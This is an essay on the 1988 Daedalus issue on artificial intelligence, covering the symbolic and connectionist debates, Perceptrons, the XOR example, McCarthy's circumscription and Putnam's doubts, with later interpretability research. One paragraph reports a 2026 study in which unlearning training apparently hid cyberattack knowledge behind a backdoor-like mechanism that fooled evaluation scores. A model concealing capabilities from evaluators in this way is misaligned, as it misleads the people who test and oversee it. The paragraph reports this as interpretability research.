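# The 1988 Daedalus issue on artificial intelligence and its return in the 2022 issue "AI &amp; Society"

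## How the 1988 issue came about and who wrote in it

The Winter 1988 issue of *Daedalus* (volume 117, number 1), titled *Artificial Intelligence*, contains fourteen essays by eighteen authors on what some forty years of research had achieved and whether it had taught anyone much about the mind. *Daedalus* is the quarterly journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its editor, Stephen Graubard, brought in founders of the field, brain scientists, physicists and philosophers, some of whom thought the field had accomplished very little. MIT Press reissued the essays in paperback on 3 October 1988 as Graubard's *The Artificial Intelligence Debate: False Starts, Real Foundations*.

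### The two camps and their vocabulary

Much of the issue concerns the choice between two ways of building an intelligent machine. In symbolic AI, a program follows explicit rules to manipulate symbols that stand for things. In connectionism, a network of simple neuron-like units learns a task by adjusting the strengths of its connections, without anyone writing down the rules for the task.

The symbolic camp's central belief was the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out in 1975 when they received the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. It holds that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." The writer Pamela McCorduck explains the terms in *Daedalus*. "Physical" means that engineers can build the system from parts that obey the laws of physics. A symbol system is a collection of patterns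 together with processes that create, change and destroy them, and the patterns can stand for objects, processes or other patterns. "Necessary" means that anything that shows general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any symbol system of enough size can be organized to show general intelligence. Either claim could fail without the other, so a machine that became intelligent without being a symbol system would refute only the claim of necessity.

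Symbolic AI also had a commercial product, the expert system, which applies hand-written rules from specialists to a narrow field. The first was DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and others began at Stanford in the mid-1960s to work out the composition of organic molecules, then a job for chemists with doctorates. McCorduck divides an expert system into a knowledge base (the specialists' facts, assumptions and rules of thumb), a database about the objects in question, and an "inference engine" that draws conclusions from both. By 1988 such systems were a business worth millions of dollars.

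A unit in a network only multiplies each incoming signal by the weight, or strength, of its connection, adds up the results, and switches on if the total is high enough. Jack Cowan and David Sharp illustrate this with the formal neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x and y, each equal to 1 when active and 0 when not. Both have weight +1, and the unit also receives a constant signal of −2. If it switches on only when x + y − 2 reaches zero, it needs both inputs, so it computes a logical "and." If the −2 is changed to −1, either input is enough, and the unit computes "or." A network's behavior depends on numbers like these, and it learns when some procedure changes them.

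Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, was an early network that learned in this way. The simplest perceptrons have one layer of adjustable connections. More capable networks also have hidden units between the input and the output. These networks are harder to train because a wrong output does not show which inner connections caused the error. Backpropagation works backward from the output to calculate how changing each connection would affect the error, then adjusts the connections to reduce it.

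### A plan that events overtook

Herman Feshbach, the Academy's president, called a small meeting to discuss what an issue on AI might treat, and a conference at the Academy's house then set the agenda. The planners wanted several generations of researchers and insisted on including critics. They do not seem to have had neural networks in mind. Seymour Papert, the MIT mathematician whose essay comes first in *Daedalus*, took part in a planning meeting late in 1985. He knew that connectionist research was growing and assumed that most of the others knew it too. But nobody predicted that it would soon be the main topic wherever people discussed AI, and Papert writes that he would have been incredulous if anyone had.

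In 1986, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work that laid out the connectionist program. According to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, it sold six thousand copies the day it went on sale. The *New York Times Book Review* covered the subject in January 1987. Papert says that the contents of the issue reflect this movement "more than any deliberate plan," and the titles support this. Four of the fourteen mention the brain, neural nets or connectionism, while one mentions logic and none mentions expert systems.

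Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, gave the journal a grant and lent its conference rooms. The authors met there to argue over early drafts, in discussions that Graubard calls "animated and contentious." The issue lists an advisory board of 28 people, made up of all 18 authors and 10 others. The circle was fairly closed, but its members did read one another. Robert Sokolowski, a philosopher at the Catholic University of America, thanks John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence," for pointing out a survey of the logics that McCarthy favored. Sokolowski then quotes the survey to show that those logics could not yet handle one reasoner's beliefs about how another reasons.

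### What Graubard made of it

Graubard's preface begins with the name "artificial intelligence." He argues that the name, by implying that a machine might soon match the human brain, encouraged early researchers to exaggerate and so made them "hostage to critics." He also argues that it gathered a self-conscious community around a kind of inquiry that nobody had tried before. The second point is easier to accept than the first, because researchers exaggerated under other names too. Rosenblatt did not use the name, yet the Dreyfuses show in *Daedalus* that at the end of the 1950s he was announcing the perceptron as the first machine "capable of having original ideas." Simon was making equally large claims for symbolic programs.

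The one result on which Graubard found substantial agreement was that expert systems were a technological breakthrough. The authors disagreed about whether these systems had contributed anything to science and, more broadly, whether AI had improved anyone's understanding of the mind. Graubard advised readers to take the issue as "a collection of dialogues" and not to look for one side that defends all of AI and another that dismisses it. Some authors stress what the field has done and what may be coming, while others think it has barely begun a long task. They also argue about AI's philosophical assumptions. Graubard noticed a generation gap between the "fathers" of AI and their "children," and he mentioned authors who expected neither programs nor networks to be enough without some further synthesis.

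Sokolowski's essay responds to the complaint about the name by distinguishing two senses of "artificial." Artificial flowers only look like flowers, but artificial light really is light. He asks which sense applies to artificial intelligence, and doubts that behavior alone can settle it, since even paper flowers can look real from the right angle. He suggests comparing the computer with writing instead of the usual comparison with the brain. Writing already stores thought outside the person who had it, and works in that person's absence. On this view, expert systems are the "horseless carriages" of AI, early devices that copy an old form before anyone has discovered the new one.

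Sokolowski then names three things that natural intelligence does besides drawing conclusions from premises: it can report how matters look to someone else, it can notice a distinction that nobody has drawn for it, and it wants things. He leaves open whether a machine could do any of these. His picture of AI as deduction fits the symbolic camp far better than the connectionist one. The Dreyfuses' essay, printed just before his, describes a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned about family relationships. Some of its units came to correspond roughly to features such as generation and nationality, although nobody had supplied those features. The network is relevant to Sokolowski's question about distinctions, but it is a weak example because most of its units could not be interpreted this way.

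McCorduck is the most sympathetic of the authors to symbolic AI. Her main example is AARON, a program by the painter Harold Cohen that draws people in tropical gardens. AARON cannot see but works from rules Cohen gave it about how joints move, how bodies balance and how plants grow, and it produces thousands of drawings. McCorduck compares this to the way biologists grow cells in a dish, studying a part to understand the whole. She concedes that many people will not call a part of intelligence intelligent once it is separated from the rest, and she does not really answer their objection.

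### The fourteen essays

The essays appear here in the order of the issue.

| Author | Field or camp | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Seymour Papert | Mathematics and education; co-author of *Perceptrons* | AI should give up the search for one universal mechanism and study how kinds of knowing differ. |
| Hubert L. Dreyfus and Stuart E. Dreyfus | Philosophy and operations research; critics of symbolic AI | Symbolic AI is failing because everyday know-how may have no theory behind it; networks have earned a chance, but may fail too. |
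| Robert Sokolowski | Philosophy | AI is best understood as a transformation of writing. |
| Pamela McCorduck | Writer and historian of AI; sympathetic to symbolic AI | AI is becoming a science of intelligent behavior, and its influence reaches as far as art. |
| Jack D. Cowan and David H. Sharp | Mathematical biology and physics | The basic problem, for minds and machines, is how a network represents outside events. |
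| Jacob T. Schwartz | Mathematics and computer science | Neuroscience and AI have begun to have something to offer each other. |
| George N. Reeke, Jr., and Gerald M. Edelman | Neuroscience | AI should start from the biology of real brains. |
| W. Daniel Hillis | Parallel computer design | Intelligence may emerge from the interaction of many simple parts. |
| David L. Waltz | AI and parallel computing | Highly parallel machines that work from associative memory are a promising road to real intelligence. |
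| Anya Hurlbert and Tomaso Poggio | Vision research | Seeing is a hard problem of intelligence in its own right, and AI has to solve it. |
| Sherry Turkle | Sociology of technology | The newer, decentralized AI has common ground with psychoanalysis. |
| Hilary Putnam | Philosophy; critic | AI has so far told us very little about the mind, and an issue on it is premature. |
| Daniel C. Dennett | Philosophy; sympathetic to AI | AI researchers work on philosophical problems, and philosophers can learn from them. |
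| John McCarthy | Symbolic AI; a founder of the field | Mathematical logic can express common sense, if programs can also withdraw conclusions. |

Newell, Simon and Marvin Minsky are among the people these essays discuss most, but none of them wrote one, although Newell sat on the advisory board. Readers of *Daedalus* therefore met Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis in McCorduck's friendly summary and in the Dreyfuses' essay, which quotes it to argue that it is failing. McCarthy could not fully represent their approach because he wanted to build AI on mathematical logic, whereas Newell and Simon, by McCorduck's account, were "not much taken with logic" and started from the way people solve problems.

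Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton are also missing, perhaps because the planning began before their work became famous. Papert and the Dreyfuses wrote much of the issue's account of the new networks. Papert had co-written the best-known attack on earlier networks, and the Dreyfuses welcomed networks largely as evidence against symbolic AI. Cowan and Sharp were neural modelers, but from an older and more biological line of the field.

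### An obituary, and a reply

Joseph Agassi, a philosopher of science from Karl Popper's circle, read the whole issue as a death notice in his review for the newsletter of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The computer science bibliography dblp, under *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 105* (1988), lists the review in July 1988, on pages 15 to 22. The piece is better known today as a chapter in a 2003 Springer volume. That chapter is almost certainly a reprint, because Agassi, in *Publications*, does not include it among the pieces that were new to the book.

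Agassi (2003) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI began as the vision of a computer that could match human intelligence in every respect, including learning a language and contributing to art and science. The American research establishment had officially adopted that vision. Agassi read the *Daedalus* issue as announcing that this recognition was over and that partial systems, meaning expert systems, were quietly replacing "AI proper."

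Graubard's preface gives this reading some support, since expert systems are the one achievement on which he reports much agreement. The essays support it less, because Sokolowski treats expert systems as a primitive beginning and the excitement in the issue is mostly about networks, whose supporters kept the original aim and thought they had found a better way to reach it. It is also a stretch to treat a journal issue, even one with funding from a national laboratory, as a decision about what the government would fund.

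Agassi criticized McCarthy's essay in particular. McCarthy held that some everyday thinking is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn a conclusion already drawn. In ordinary logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when someone adds another. Agassi replied that McCarthy's examples involved no departure from logic, because people speak within a context that they take as agreed and change that context when someone corrects them.

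McCarthy (1988) gave the answer in a letter to the editor drafted in early September, after first asking Agassi whether the printers had garbled one of Agassi's sentences. McCarthy had claimed only that some important parts of ordinary thinking are nonmonotonic. In his example, a program that knows the usual facts about birds should conclude that a bird named Tweety flies, but should not conclude this if someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. Some people had told McCarthy that probability theory would handle the case better. He answered that a program that has been told nothing about penguins must still use "some encoding of the fact that this is all that was said." This also answers Agassi, because even if people may well keep track of context without noticing, a programmer who wants a machine to do it has to find some way of writing the context down.

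## Neural networks in 1988: why they came back and whether they would scale

For about fifteen years before 1988, the symbolic AI that McCarthy was defending had almost no competition from neural networks. Interest in networks had collapsed around 1970, and *Daedalus* contains two accounts of why. Both center on *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out mathematically what Rosenblatt's simplest networks could and could not do. Neither account is neutral, because Papert was defending his own book and Hubert Dreyfus had been arguing with AI researchers since he taught philosophy at MIT in the mid-1960s.

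### Two histories of *Perceptrons*

According to the Dreyfuses, networks and symbolic programs looked equally promising in the early 1960s, and both sides exaggerated. Minsky and Papert ran an MIT laboratory that competed with the perceptron projects for money, and they began circulating drafts of their book around 1965. Their theorems were correct but covered only networks with one layer of adjustable connections. One theorem shows that such a network needs an impractical amount of machinery to tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. Rosenblatt had also written about networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert left these out of their mathematics but still offered "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile," meaning that extra layers would not help much.

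The Dreyfuses ask why so many researchers found this convincing. One of their answers is a prejudice against holism, the idea that knowledge can be spread across a whole network without dividing into separate pieces. Minsky and Papert had written that they wanted to dispel a "holistic" misconception. But the Dreyfuses call this answer too simple and add another. A perceptron needed a huge amount of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while symbolic programs were already proving theorems in logic. Researchers regarded theorem proving as real thinking and pattern recognition as something lesser, so they concluded that the symbolic camp was far ahead. This second answer is the stronger part of the Dreyfuses' case, because it explains how sensible people could have misjudged the two approaches.

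Papert tells the story as a version of Snow White, in which he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill network research so that its jealous sister can keep the Defense Department's money. He admits that there was "some hostility" behind their book, *Perceptrons*, and that he thought networks were wasting funds, but says its main aim was to find out which tasks networks are good for. A small one-layer perceptron can learn to tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can learn whether a figure is a single connected object. Papert thought such differences revealed something about the tasks themselves, which is why the book's subtitle is *An Introduction to Computational Geometry*. He says more than half of the book is about surprising things that perceptrons can do. He thinks the field treated it as proof that network research should end because researchers wanted one mechanism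 that would explain all of intelligence, and had funders to impress.

In both accounts, readers took the theorems to prove much more than they did, so the two agree more than their tone suggests. The sentence about sterility counts against Papert's account of what he and Minsky intended, and his essay does not mention it. It is less clear that a fairer book would have saved network research. Jack Cowan and David Sharp report that Rosenblatt introduced a training procedure for hidden units in 1961 that "almost solved the problem," and that successful procedures did not appear until 1985. Network research would probably have struggled in the 1970s anyway, although with more money somebody might have found a successful procedure sooner.

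### The exclusive-or problem

Papert judges the revival by one tiny example from *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a network he calls Exor. It has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when they differ. Logicians call this function "exclusive or" because it means one or the other but not both.

No single threshold unit can compute it. Suppose the unit gives its inputs x and y the weights a and b, receives a constant signal c, and switches on when ax + by + c is at least zero. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

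- With both inputs at 0 it must stay off, so c < 0.
- With only x active it must switch on, so a + c ≥ 0.
- With only y active it must switch on, so b + c ≥ 0.
- With both active it must stay off, so a + b + c < 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b + 2c ≥ 0, which is the same as a + b + c ≥ −c. Since c is negative, −c is positive, so a + b + c must be greater than zero. The last condition requires it to be less than zero, so no choice of weights will work.

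One hidden unit is enough to fix this. The hidden unit h switches on only when both inputs are active, and then sends the output unit a signal of −2. The output unit also receives x and y directly, plus a constant −1.

| x | y | Hidden unit: x + y − 2 | h | Output unit: x + y − 2h − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
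| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | no |

A person can find these weights in a few minutes. Exor needed 2,232 training repetitions, which Cowan and Sharp count as 558 sweeps through the four patterns. It also arrived at a different arrangement, in which a hidden unit switches on when neither input is active.

Papert did not know whether to be more impressed that the network had learned exor at all or that it had learned so slowly. He wanted a theory of tasks that would explain why this one took 2,232 repetitions, and he offered the beginning of one. To learn exor, a network has to learn to output yes when only x is active and also when only y is active. Each task is easy by itself. A single unit that switches on when x − y − 1 reaches zero handles the first, and swapping x and y gives a unit for the second. The difficulty appears only when one network has to learn both. *Perceptrons* proves that a combined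 task can sometimes be harder than each of its parts by an arbitrarily large factor.

Connectionists were proud that their networks spread each piece of knowledge over many connections. Papert suspected that this had a drawback, just as doing everything in one room causes problems that people avoid by using separate rooms. He knew that this intuition could mislead, because a hologram stores a whole picture throughout its surface, and losing a part of it only blurs the image. He therefore wanted each case investigated mathematically, and until then he would assume that a new kind of network might have the same problem as the perceptron. It was reasonable to ask for proof, but his argument was weak evidence of an actual problem, since the theorem was about perceptrons and Papert himself called Exor "a very mild case."

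### Were the new results only toys?

Papert's broader complaint was about size. He writes that the celebrated demonstrations all ran on small computers and that researchers could easily have done them in 1970. He and Minsky suggested that the whole structure of connectionist theory might rest "on quicksand," because nobody had shown by analysis that networks would keep performing well at a realistic size. They expected networks to scale very badly, like programs that search through every possibility. Papert therefore gave a cultural explanation for the revival, citing the prestige of biology and supercomputers and a general turn away from hard-edged rationalism.

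He was probably right about the computers, but Cowan and Sharp describe a technical advance that he plays down. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect on the output. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output varies gradually. With these, a slight change in a hidden connection slightly changes the answer, and backpropagation can calculate by how much. A computer of 1970 could have run the procedure, but by Cowan and Sharp's account nobody had a successful version of it then.

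Their survey in *Daedalus* also reports results somewhat beyond Exor. One network learned to tell a T from a C in any position or orientation after 5,000 to 10,000 presentations, a task that Minsky and Papert had proved impossible for elementary perceptrons. NETtalk, by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, learned to turn English text into speech sounds. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, and trained on about 1,000 words of a child's informal talk. After about 50,000 presentations, its accuracy was about 95 percent. On a further 439 words from the same child, many of them new to the network, accuracy was 78 percent. A badly damaged copy was still about 40 percent accurate and recovered quickly with retraining.

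Cowan and Sharp were sometimes generous to neural networks. They wrote that a network of the kind John Hopfield had devised compared "quite favorably" with one of the better conventional methods at finding a short tour of thirty cities, but the network's tour was 19 percent longer (5.07 against 4.26). They took the scaling problem seriously, and described attempts to solve it by building large networks out of smaller modules or by generating the connections from a few repeated rules. They thought that every success so far had depended on a designer who understood the task in advance, and they expected slow progress until science could explain how the brain embodies ideas and intentions.

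David Waltz, who worked on parallel computing, was more hopeful, and preferred memory to search as a basis for intelligence. Search had already caused problems in symbolic AI. Sir James Lighthill's critical report of 1973 had blamed the field's disappointments partly on the "combinatorial explosion," the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a program is given more to consider. A machine with an associative memory could avoid some of this by retrieving something that resembles the present case. In the networks that Cowan and Sharp describe, a fragment of a stored pattern is enough to retrieve the rest. The approach required large, fast memories, which were expensive.

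It also needed powerful machines. Waltz put the strongest computers of the time at about one four-millionth of the brain's power, a gap of 22 doublings. Such estimates were very rough. In the same issue, Cowan and Sharp estimate that the human brain has about ten billion neurons, while Jacob Schwartz estimates about 100 billion and possibly ten times as many. Schwartz's estimate of how much information the brain moves each second may be off by a factor of 100, or more than six doublings, in either direction.

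The neuroscientists George Reeke and Gerald Edelman, who wanted AI to start from biology, objected to both camps, arguing that even a network of simplified units is far from a real brain. Even some people who liked networks partly agreed. Cowan and Sharp considered it "highly unlikely" that brains use anything like backpropagation, and Papert remarked that connectionist models used biological metaphors without depending on biological findings.

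### What happened when networks grew

The quicksand warning was wrong as a forecast. If every unit in one layer of NETtalk connects to every unit in the next, it has roughly 18,000 connections. The largest language models that interpretability researchers now study have trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that are mostly connection strengths. Even one trillion is more than fifty million times NETtalk's total. These models still learn by backpropagation, and after learning to predict text they can answer questions, write programs and do mathematics. Papert's complaint about theory has held up better, because researchers mostly built bigger networks, saw that they scaled, and only afterward looked for explanations.

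Cowan and Sharp were also too pessimistic, since AI progressed rapidly without an explanation of the brain. That progress is evidence against Reeke and Edelman's advice about how to build AI, although their views about brains could still be right.

A language model also combines an enormous number of tasks in one network, which Papert expected to take a lot of resources. This may be possible partly because only some of the model's units matter at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 openly available models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The researcher measured how many hidden units a model must keep for each token, a word or piece of a word, to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5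 percent in the largest, although the number of units needed rose about twentyfold. The larger networks therefore use more units for each token but leave a larger share idle, which is somewhat like dividing a network into separate parts. The test did not measure the resources needed to learn tasks together, so it cannot settle Papert's question.

### Can anyone name what a hidden unit does?

The Dreyfuses had two doubts of their own about networks, one of which concerned the hidden units. Cowan and Sharp were pleased that Hinton's family-tree network had developed one unit that separated English people from Italians and another that tracked the branch of the family. The Dreyfuses replied that people had constructed family relationships out of such features, so they were easy to find there. Even the interpretable units also responded to other features. In calculations with Hinton's model,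 the network seemed to learn the same facts from some random starting weights without any obvious use of nationality or family branch.

One can always invent a name for the set of patterns a unit detects. But the Dreyfuses argued that these names would not describe any lasting structure in the subject, because teaching the network a single new fact would change what some of the units detected. This conclusion suited the Dreyfuses, because if a network could act intelligently without units that match human concepts, then intelligence might not need a theory of the world at all.

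For a long time the evidence mostly favored them. The AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons, the current term for hidden units, are not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was "superposition," in which a network with too few neurons was thought to pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. This is a different sense of the word from Papert's, which referred to combined tasks. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to translate the first network's activity into more readable units.

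In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak a response one counts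 and on what qualifies as a single job.

Cammarata's colleagues then tried a harder test, predicting what a neuron does from a short description of it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave such descriptions to another model, which predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. They also found neurons that do mix unrelated things.

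In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron helps a model produce the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which fits the connectionist picture of knowledge spread across a network. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still readable.

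Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be true, because knowing the main job of each part does not explain how billions of parts work together. For the same reason, the Dreyfuses could accept most of the new results and still deny that a network contains a theory of its subject. But their expectation that most units would have no meaning people could name now looks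 wrong.

### Which rule has the network learned?

The Dreyfuses also doubted that a network would generalize as its designer intended. Any set of examples fits more than one rule. After 1, 2, 4, the next number could be 8 if the rule is doubling, or 7 if the steps grow by one each time. When a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer may say that it failed to generalize, but the Dreyfuses thought one could equally well say that it had been following a different rule that also fit the examples.

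Designers tried to prevent this by restricting the kinds of rule a network could learn. In the network that distinguished T from C, for example, each hidden unit received input from only a three-by-three patch of the image. The Dreyfuses accepted that such restrictions work on toy problems. But they argued that the designer then supplies the good sense, and that the network will fail when the context changes. They suggested that a network might need a humanlike body and human needs to share people's sense of what is reasonable. Language models have neither, and still respond sensibly to a wide range of requests that nobody planned for, so this requirement was too strong.

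The basic worry was sound, though, and a recent experiment on "unlearning" illustrates it. Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it scores worse on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. The unlearning that generalized seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, a concealed mechanism that changes a model's behavior when a particular kind of input appears. The developers wanted the model to forget, but it seems to have learned something closer to answering badly whenever the subject comes up. Either would lower the test score, so the developers could not tell from the score which had happened.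 Shone and Dunlap found the difference by comparing individual neurons before and after the training.

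## Common sense and the mind: the dispute among McCarthy, the Dreyfuses, Putnam and Dennett

The Dreyfuses direct most of their essay at symbolic AI and raise their doubts about networks near the end. They argue that everyday understanding may be know-how, which they define as "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases," rather than a body of facts. If so, nobody can give it to a machine by writing down facts and rules, however long the list.

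### Why the Dreyfuses expected rules to fail

The Dreyfuses argue that most Western philosophers since Plato have assumed that understanding a subject means having a theory of it. Such a theory consists of basic elements that mean the same in any context, plus principles that relate them. Leibniz applied this even to the unwritten skills of craftsmen, which he considered "just another theory more complex and particular." Symbolic AI depends on Leibniz being right, because a programmer can write down a skill as rules only if a theory underlies it.

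The Dreyfuses take their case against this assumption from two twentieth-century philosophers. Ludwig Wittgenstein spent years looking for the basic objects that his early theory required, then gave the theory up. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he wrote that it makes no sense to speak absolutely of the "simple parts of a chair." A carpenter and a chemist would divide the same chair differently, each for their own purpose. A programmer who wants elements without any purpose is therefore removing the purpose that made them useful.

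Martin Heidegger used the example of a hammer. Someone using one normally relies on skill, not on facts about hammers, and the skill makes sense only among other tools, jobs and social roles. People absorb this background by growing up in a society. Heidegger's mentor, Edmund Husserl, thought the background was a complicated system of beliefs, and tried to write out the rules by which people recognize ordinary objects. After 25 years he was still adding more of everyday life, and at seventy-five he called the work an "infinite task." The Dreyfuses thought Minsky had begun the same task in 1973 with "frames," data structures for standard situations such as a child's birthday party. A frame supplies the usual details by default until more specific information replaces them.

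Before frames, researchers at MIT tried to write programs that needed as little everyday knowledge as possible. The programs worked in "microworlds," small artificial domains such as the blocks that Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could answer questions about and rearrange. The researchers hoped to make these domains more realistic and eventually join them together. The Dreyfuses replied that real domains, such as business or the theater, are elaborations of everyday life and depend on it. Microworlds leave everyday life out, so joining them would not produce it. Winograd "lost faith" in AI and by 1988 was teaching Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford.

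The Dreyfuses concluded that symbolic AI had become a "degenerating research program," the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's term for a line of research that keeps patching its theory to cope with failures and no longer discovers much. Their best evidence came from attempts to write down the everyday physics a child understands, such as how liquids and solids behave. The people who tried this either needed more common sense to interpret their own rules or produced formulas too complex to be in a child's mind. The child may instead have learned typical cases from years of play.

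This is good evidence that the theory is hard to find, but the claim that no theory exists is a guess. The Dreyfuses mostly present it as a guess, but then say that AI had tested the whole rationalist tradition in practice and that the tradition had failed. Thirty years of programming was a limited test of such a broad claim. They also say that the commonsense knowledge problem had blocked all progress in theoretical AI for a decade, but McCarthy and others developed nonmonotonic logic during that decade.

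### McCarthy's case for writing facts down

McCarthy agreed that common sense was hard to express in logic, and concluded that logic needed extending. In 1960 he had proposed an "advice taker," a program that people could improve just by telling it things. It would have common sense if it worked out for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew. He admitted in *Daedalus* that this was still a long way off.

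McCarthy wanted to store facts as sentences mainly so that other programs could use them. A fact written into a program's instructions helps only that program. A sentence can be true in situations its author never considered, and whoever supplies it does not need to know how the receiving program works. He called the existing methods of teaching computers "education by brain surgery." He then distinguished four levels at which programs use logic.

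| Level | Use of logic | Examples and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program stores no sentences, and its "beliefs" are implicit in its state. | A thermostat "believes" that the room is too hot and turns on the cooling. |
| 2 | The program stores sentences but draws conclusions by special-purpose methods. | Expert systems work this way. They are fast, but adding a true sentence can spoil them. |
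| 3 | The program stores sentences in standard logic and makes logical deductions. | From "all purple vegetables are eggplants" and "Gertrude is a purple vegetable," it deduces that Gertrude is an eggplant. It may also produce many useless conclusions. |
| 4 | The program stores general facts about the world that any other program can use. | This was still a goal. |

The eggplant rule also shows why programs at level 3 could not share their facts. It works in a small database but is false in general, since red cabbage is a counterexample.

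General facts have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. In McCarthy's example, a boat can cross a river unless it leaks, or has no oars, or somebody has built a fence down the middle of the river. His solution was a form of nonmonotonic reasoning called circumscription. The program considers only the situations in which all its stored sentences are true and as little as possible is abnormal. If its stored sentences don't imply an obstacle, it concludes that the boat can cross. Adding a sentence about a fence changes which situations it considers, and therefore its conclusion.

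This partly answers the Dreyfuses, because the program doesn't need a complete list of obstacles. But it still has to recognize that a fence in a river is an obstacle to a boat, and the Dreyfuses doubted that anyone could write down the understanding this requires.

### The Yale shooting problem

Drew McDermott, who had become discouraged about using logic in AI, devised a short story as a challenge to such methods. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Somebody loads the gun, waits, then fires it at Fred. The program has five rules:

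1. A living person stays alive until something happens to him.
2. Loading a gun makes it loaded.
3. A loaded gun stays loaded until something unloads it.
4. Shooting unloads a gun.
5. Shooting a loaded gun at a person kills him.

The program should conclude that Fred dies. But the rules do not exclude other events, so the program has to assume there were none by minimizing exceptions to rules 1 and 3, which leaves two possible histories.

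| Moment | Intended history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Gun unloaded, Fred alive | Gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| After loading | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun loaded, Fred alive |
| After the wait | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| After the shot | Gun unloaded, Fred dead | Gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| Exception found only here | Fred does not stay alive | The gun does not stay loaded during the wait |

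In the unintended history, the gun becomes unloaded for some unspecified reason. This breaks none of the rules, and rule 5 does not apply because the gun is empty when somebody fires it. Circumscription rejects a history only if another history needs only some of its exceptions and no others. Here each history has an exception that the other avoids, so the program cannot reject either and cannot conclude that Fred dies.

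People see at once that the shot is a reason for Fred to die and that there is no reason in the story for the gun to become unloaded. Vladimir Lifschitz expressed the story in logic so that nothing happens without a reason, which gives the right answer. McCarthy thought this worked well here but would need further changes. It was progress, although it took expert logicians to make a program handle a story that most people would find trivial.

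McCarthy wrote that human-level intelligence might take five years, "and maybe it will take five hundred." He also allowed that approaches closer to biology might eventually succeed, though most of those tried since the 1950s had "dried up."

### Putnam's question

The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, asks whether AI has taught anyone anything important about the mind, and is inclined to say no. He credits the idea of the mind as a computer to Alan Turing and earlier thinkers, not to AI. A famous AI researcher once told him that machines could now understand children's stories. Putnam knew the program the researcher meant and pointed out that somebody had to revise it for each new story.

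He also doubted that there was a single program for AI to discover. The biologist François Jacob had compared evolution to a tinker who tries out spare parts and keeps whatever works. A mind built this way might consist of billions of separate tricks, with no "Master Program" behind them. AI might then never get very far, except perhaps in relatively closed areas such as proving theorems.

Putnam's main example of the difficulty is induction, or drawing general conclusions from particular cases. He borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose that nobody who has ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. These cases support the rule that people who enter the building do not speak Inuit. But if Ukuk, an Inuit speaker from Alaska, walks in, nobody expects him to lose the language. Goodman answers that a better-supported rule takes precedence, namely that people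 do not lose languages by entering new places. Putnam objects that he would have known this as a child, without any idea how often experience had confirmed either rule.

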